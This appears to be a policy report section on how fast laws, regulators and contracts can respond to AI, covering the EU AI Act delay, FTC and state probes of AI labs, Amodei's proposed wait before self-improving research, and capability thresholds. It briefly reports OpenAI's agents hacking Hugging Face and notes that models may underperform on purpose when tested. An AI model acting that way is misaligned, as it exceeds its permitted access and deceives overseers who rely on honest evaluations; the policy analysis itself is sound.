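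Some kinds of misuse also grow with adoption, so a government can watch the two together. A single attacker may be enough to shut down a power grid, but fraud and cheating in schools do most of their harm when many people commit them. Other attacks require the victim to have adopted AI, such as a forged letter that tricks an insurer's AI claims agent into making a payment.

The most serious difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's position is that slow adoption also delays defence. They expect organisations to take years to absorb AI because budgets, habits and approvals get in the way. Hospitals and small towns face the same obstacles when they try to improve their security, while attackers face almost none. Slow change may protect employees' jobs, but it also leaves their organisations' systems open to attack for longer. Someone who believes that diffusion takes decades should therefore want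 governments to start paying for defences earlier than someone who thinks hospitals will adapt quickly.

The third category is linked to the other two. Customers' payments help fund the computing power that labs use to train stronger models, so fast sales can speed up progress inside a lab. A lab that automates much of its research will then bring stronger models to market sooner, which also shortens the time before attackers have similar ones. The categories are useful for deciding what to measure this year, but they could mislead a government that assumed slow adoption gave it a fixed amount of time to act.

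Dangers inside a lab also violate the assumption, shared by both economic models, that the government sees evidence of harm as soon as it appears. The economic models differ only in whether time or use produces that evidence. When a lab runs an unreleased model on its own computers, the lab gets the evidence and decides whom to tell, so neither waiting nor wider adoption will inform the government.

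The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considers voluntary reports from companies insufficient. It calls for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how labs use their models internally, all before the next major incident. Even someone who expects AI to spread slowly could accept these measures, because they restrict no product and make later restrictions better informed. In an essay on what it calls "radical optionality", LawAI argues that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to preserve their ability to act, whenever they expect it to arrive. That ability has to exist before it is needed, because a government can't investigate an incident until it has the power to do so.

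## How fast laws, regulators and contracts can act

The European Union took 39 months to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. The US Commerce Department got Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market three days after it went on sale. The Act covers every company that sells AI in the EU, while the department's order covered two models for 18 days. Most other ways a government can act on AI fall between these two in both speed and reach.

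### The EU's AI Act, from 2021 to 2028

The Act bans a few uses of AI and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or pricing health insurance. It sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

| Step | Date | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 |
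| Stand-alone high-risk uses, original date | August 2026 | 63 |
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, new date | December 2027 | 79 |
| High-risk AI inside products, new date | August 2028 | 87 |

ChatGPT came out 19 months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission's draft had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during the negotiations. If the EU had moved faster, it might have passed a law without those duties and then had to legislate again.

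China wrote its first rules on AI-generated content too early, issuing them five days before ChatGPT's launch. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, argues that ChatGPT made even the terminology of those rules obsolete. This is a little harsh, since their main requirement, labelling synthetic content, is still useful. China corrected its rules quickly. Its new rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's launch, while the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect 32 months after it.

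#### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, and the final version entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the original deadline for stand-alone high-risk uses. The European Parliament had approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports.

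The new law delays the rules for stand-alone uses by 16 months and those for AI inside products by 12 months. It leaves in place the duties that already applied, including those for general-purpose models (Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* lists them). It also bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual deepfakes, after a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's lab.

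Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the "delayed preparation" of standards. These standards turn a general duty, such as making a system accurate enough, into tests that a company can carry out. Without them, an insurer would have to work out for itself what the law required of its pricing model. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that several standards had gone out for public consultation in spring 2026 and that others were close to approval.

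When the Council, which represents national governments, announced the final vote, it cited competitiveness and legal certainty (EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*). Companies that want lighter rules usually make the same arguments. But legislators rarely name lobbying as their reason, so the official texts can't show how much industry pressure mattered. The legislators did not give slow adoption as a reason.

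The delay could have effects well after 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only after a significant change in its design, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. An insurer that installs a pricing system in November 2027 might therefore run it for years without having to comply. That period could be much shorter if replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, because companies may do that several times a year.

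### Investigations and lawsuits under existing law

A regulator can act sooner if an existing law covers the conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the American ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It opened a probe of AI companies in summer 2026 and had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands ran to 50 pages for each company and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

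The FTC went from opening a case to questioning executives in a few months, but it has not yet announced any findings. It can also use a separate power to order companies to provide information for market studies, as it did for a 2025 inquiry into chatbots. Those studies can take years (Claims Journal, 2025).

The agency can act against a lab that misleads customers about safety, mishandles their data or bills them unfairly. It has no general power to make a lab pass a test before it trains or releases a model. It would also struggle to act over a model that only the lab's own staff use, since there are no consumers to deceive. But if a lab falsely told customers that it kept its internal models under control, the agency might be able to treat that claim as deceptive.

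An investigation can change a company's behaviour before it ends. Anthropic told investors that the FTC's probe could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. But a power this flexible is also easy to use selectively. Anthropic has warned of disproportionate scrutiny from an administration it has fought in court, and it is the only company that the FTC has named as receiving demands for testimony. (The agency says people at other AI companies received them too.)

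State attorneys general have moved at a similar pace. Several states had subpoenaed OpenAI by 13 June (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). Florida sued that month, and eight more states sued on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and helping or failing to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

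The suits also cover some of OpenAI's internal conduct. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they cite the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents. If a court accepts Iowa's claim, an old consumer law will apply to conduct that no AI statute in the state covers, but only after the damage is done.

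Lawsuits start quickly but can take years to resolve. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued Meta over similar complaints about social media, and Meta settled in August 2026. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, puts the settlement at $18 billion, while *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) attributes only $942 million to the states' approach. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards in August, two months after the subpoena became public. The investigation may have hastened the release, or OpenAI may have planned it anyway.

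A judgment against OpenAI would not bind Google or Anthropic, and nine state courts could reach nine different results. OpenAI says it wants rules that apply to the whole industry. Congress could write such rules and also stop the states from writing their own. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal that would override state AI laws for three years. The proposal's wording would determine whether suits under general consumer law could continue.

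Contracts can act faster than laws or regulators. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline seven weeks after ordering new contract language. But such terms cover only what the government buys, and a customer has less power to demand them once it has built its systems around one model.

### Amodei's proposal

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. On 30 November he followed with an outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

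*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the five parts of the CEO's outline. A lab would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly the same access as employees. A "speed limit" would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. Further legislation would moderate how fast the industry advances.

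The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials don't make them arbitrarily or in secret. In June, the Commerce Department issued an order against his company's models without a formal review by other departments, which shows why a lab might want such a process.

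#### How the wait would work

One version of the speed limit would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, and has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. A lab that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, which is a good reason to require the longer wait by law.

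Research would continue during the wait, because the lab's staff could keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster. In 90 days with the old model, the lab does work that would have taken 75 days with the new one, so it loses 15 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the lab loses 45 days. The rule would therefore have little effect while each model is only slightly more useful than the last, but a large effect if AI began to speed up research dramatically.

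It would also give outside testers time to examine the model, but they could use that time only if a law had already given them access and somebody had paid for the staff.

#### Support and the charge of regulatory capture

Support for the general idea is broader than support for Amodei's plan. On the day he published it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, present these as pleas for the same thing, but neither statement supports a 60-day wait or a government veto over training. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, calls the reception outside Anthropic "chilly".

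David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argued that testing and audits are fixed costs that a large lab can absorb but the makers of many small custom models can't. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.06% of Anthropic's October run-rate revenue, but half the revenue of a company that earned $100 million.

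Sacks's argument is much weaker if the law exempts small companies, and Amodei's outline is for frontier models. The wait would also most burden the lab with the strongest model, which might well be Anthropic. The proposal to moderate the whole industry's pace is easier to criticise, because it could protect the leaders from challengers. An exemption also has a drawback, since a small model that anyone can download and alter may have few safeguards left.

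So far companies have only made promises. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January and say AI is a priority, but one political scientist told Stanton that he expects President Trump to veto any regulation and thinks an override is unlikely.

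### What changes while a rule is on its way

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over *t* months. The share of American firms using AI was about 25% in November 2026 and has followed an S-shaped curve. Extending both trends shows how much each would change in the time that different policy measures take.

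| Measure | Time | Growth in task length | Firms using AI, from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 14 days | 1.1 times | 25.4% |
| Amodei's wait, shorter version | 60 days | 1.5 times | 26.6% |
| Amodei's wait, longer version | 90 days | 1.8 times | 27.4% |
| States' subpoena to October lawsuits | 4 months | 2.2 times | 28.3% |
| EU's postponement, proposal to force | 8 months | 4.9 times | 32% |
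| Proposed override of state laws | 3 years | 1,000 times | 60% |
| EU AI Act, proposal to force | 39 months | 1,800 times | 63% |

Over Amodei's wait, firm adoption would rise by only about two percentage points, little more than the noise in the Census Bureau's survey. The length of task that models can do would grow by half or more. (These are the trends without his rule, which would slow the second one somewhat.)

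Over 39 months both change greatly. The figure of 1,800 shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because it would mean models completing tasks that take one person about 24 years of full-time work. Growth was also slower while the EU was passing its Act. At the pre-2024 rate of about threefold a year, time horizons would have grown around 35-fold in that time. Even so, no one drafting a law at the start of such a period could know which abilities it would have to cover by the end.

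The adoption figure is less extreme but also uncertain. If only 60% of firms ever use AI, the share after 39 months would be about 50% instead of 63%. Either way, a law that took as long as the EU's would arrive after most firms that were going to adopt AI soon had done so.

### Rules that start at a threshold

A legislature can finish the slow work of lawmaking early by passing a rule that takes effect only when some measurement reaches a set level. The EU considered a similar trigger for its high-risk rules. The Commission wanted them to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. Companies can plan for a fixed date. They also help write the standards, so tying the start to the standards' completion would have given them a reason to delay.

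#### Capability

Thresholds based on what a model can do track the danger most closely. Altman and Brockman want labs to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this would be easy to game and would miss much of what makes models capable. For example, a lab could train a model to be a much better agent without improving its predictions of text.

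A lab that wants to stay below a threshold has little reason to get the best performance out of its model on any test of ability. A model may also do worse on purpose if it can tell that it is being tested. Outside evaluators with good access could reduce the first problem but probably not remove it.

The EU uses computing power as a proxy for a model's abilities. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A lab can estimate that number before training starts, and hiding it would be hard. But each year developers can train more capable models with the same amount of computing. They can also improve a finished model's results by letting it reason for longer, which doesn't add to the training total.

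When AI capabilities grow quickly, an error in measuring them only slightly changes when a rule tied to a capability threshold starts. At the current pace, the time horizon would grow from 27 hours to 100 hours in about seven months. If the test is wrong by a factor of two, a rule set to start at 100 hours would begin only 3.6 months too early or too late. The same error in measuring adoption would shift the start date much more. If a survey showed 50% of firms using AI when the true share was 25%, a rule set to start at 50% would begin about two years too early.

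Testing and enforcement also take time, so the trigger should be lower than the level that worries the government. If safeguards must be in place by the 100-hour level, and testing and enforcement take 90 days, the trigger should be about 57 hours.

#### Revenue and users

Revenue is easier to audit than a model's abilities. California's frontier AI law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares small companies, which partly answers Sacks. But a developer can build a leading model before its revenue reaches the threshold. Anthropic took in $386 million in 2024, when it was already competing with OpenAI for the best model, and would have fallen below the threshold. A lab that kept its strongest model for internal use would earn no revenue from it.

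The accounting method can also determine whether a lab is above or below the revenue threshold. A lab that sells $550 million of tokens through cloud providers, which keep 20%, has revenue of $550 million under gross accounting and $440 million under net accounting. A law could avoid this by specifying the accounting method and counting the revenue of affiliated companies together.

User thresholds suit harms that grow with the number of people exposed. When the Commission judges whether a model poses systemic risk, the AI Act presumes that the model has wide reach if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That count can miss most of the people who depend on a model, because a software company with thousands of clients may count as a single user. The count also misses those who download an open model and run it themselves, because they don't register.

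A government could instead tie a rule to the share of firms that have adopted AI, but a change in the survey question might trigger it. A rule with a 15% threshold would have taken effect in November 2025, when the Census Bureau broadened its question, though firms had barely changed how they used AI. Any threshold rule also needs a date by which it takes effect even if the threshold hasn't been reached, in case the measurement fails or nobody publishes it.

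### Whether early rules slow useful adoption

The usual objection to acting early is that rules discourage firms from using AI that would help them. The best direct evidence on this is an experiment by Cuéllar, Larsen, Lee and Webb, described in Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*. They gave randomly chosen groups of managers information about one of four kinds of regulation, such as a proposed law requiring companies to assess their own AI systems. They then asked the managers how many business processes they would adopt AI in over the next year.

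The average answer was about 3.4 processes. All four kinds of information lowered that number but led managers to attach more importance to safety. This trade-off was sharper in small firms, which have fewer resources for compliance. Managers who received the information also planned to spend a larger share of their AI budget on strategy, by two to three percentage points in most groups, and a smaller share on training staff and buying AI products.

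The researchers assigned the information about regulation at random, so it probably caused the differences. But the experiment took place before ChatGPT was released, and it measured what managers intended to do, not what they did. Reading about regulation may make managers cautious only briefly, and they may still buy the software.

The researchers reminded one of the four groups of managers that existing law on injuries, employment and civil rights already applied to AI, without mentioning new rules. These managers scaled back their plans too. So uncertainty about liability may be part of what discourages firms, and a clear rule could reduce that uncertainty. The effect varied by industry, and the researchers found no trade-off between ethical concern and adoption among car and transport firms.

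Adoption so far gives the objection only limited support. American firms in finance and insurance use AI much more often than firms overall, and those in health care use it slightly more often, though both sectors are heavily regulated. But both also do a lot of paperwork, which suits AI, so they might have adopted it even faster under lighter rules. The EU can't provide a better test yet because its duties for high-risk AI haven't started.

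The experiment is most relevant to rules for firms that use AI, like the EU's high-risk duties. Most of Amodei's proposals would instead apply to the labs. Placing an evaluator at Anthropic would not create paperwork for an insurer, and making Anthropic wait before using a model in its own research needn't delay the insurer's access to that model. Mandatory testing before release could delay access, but if it held up each new model by 60 days, the insurer would use the previous one in the meantime, which is a small loss for processing claims.
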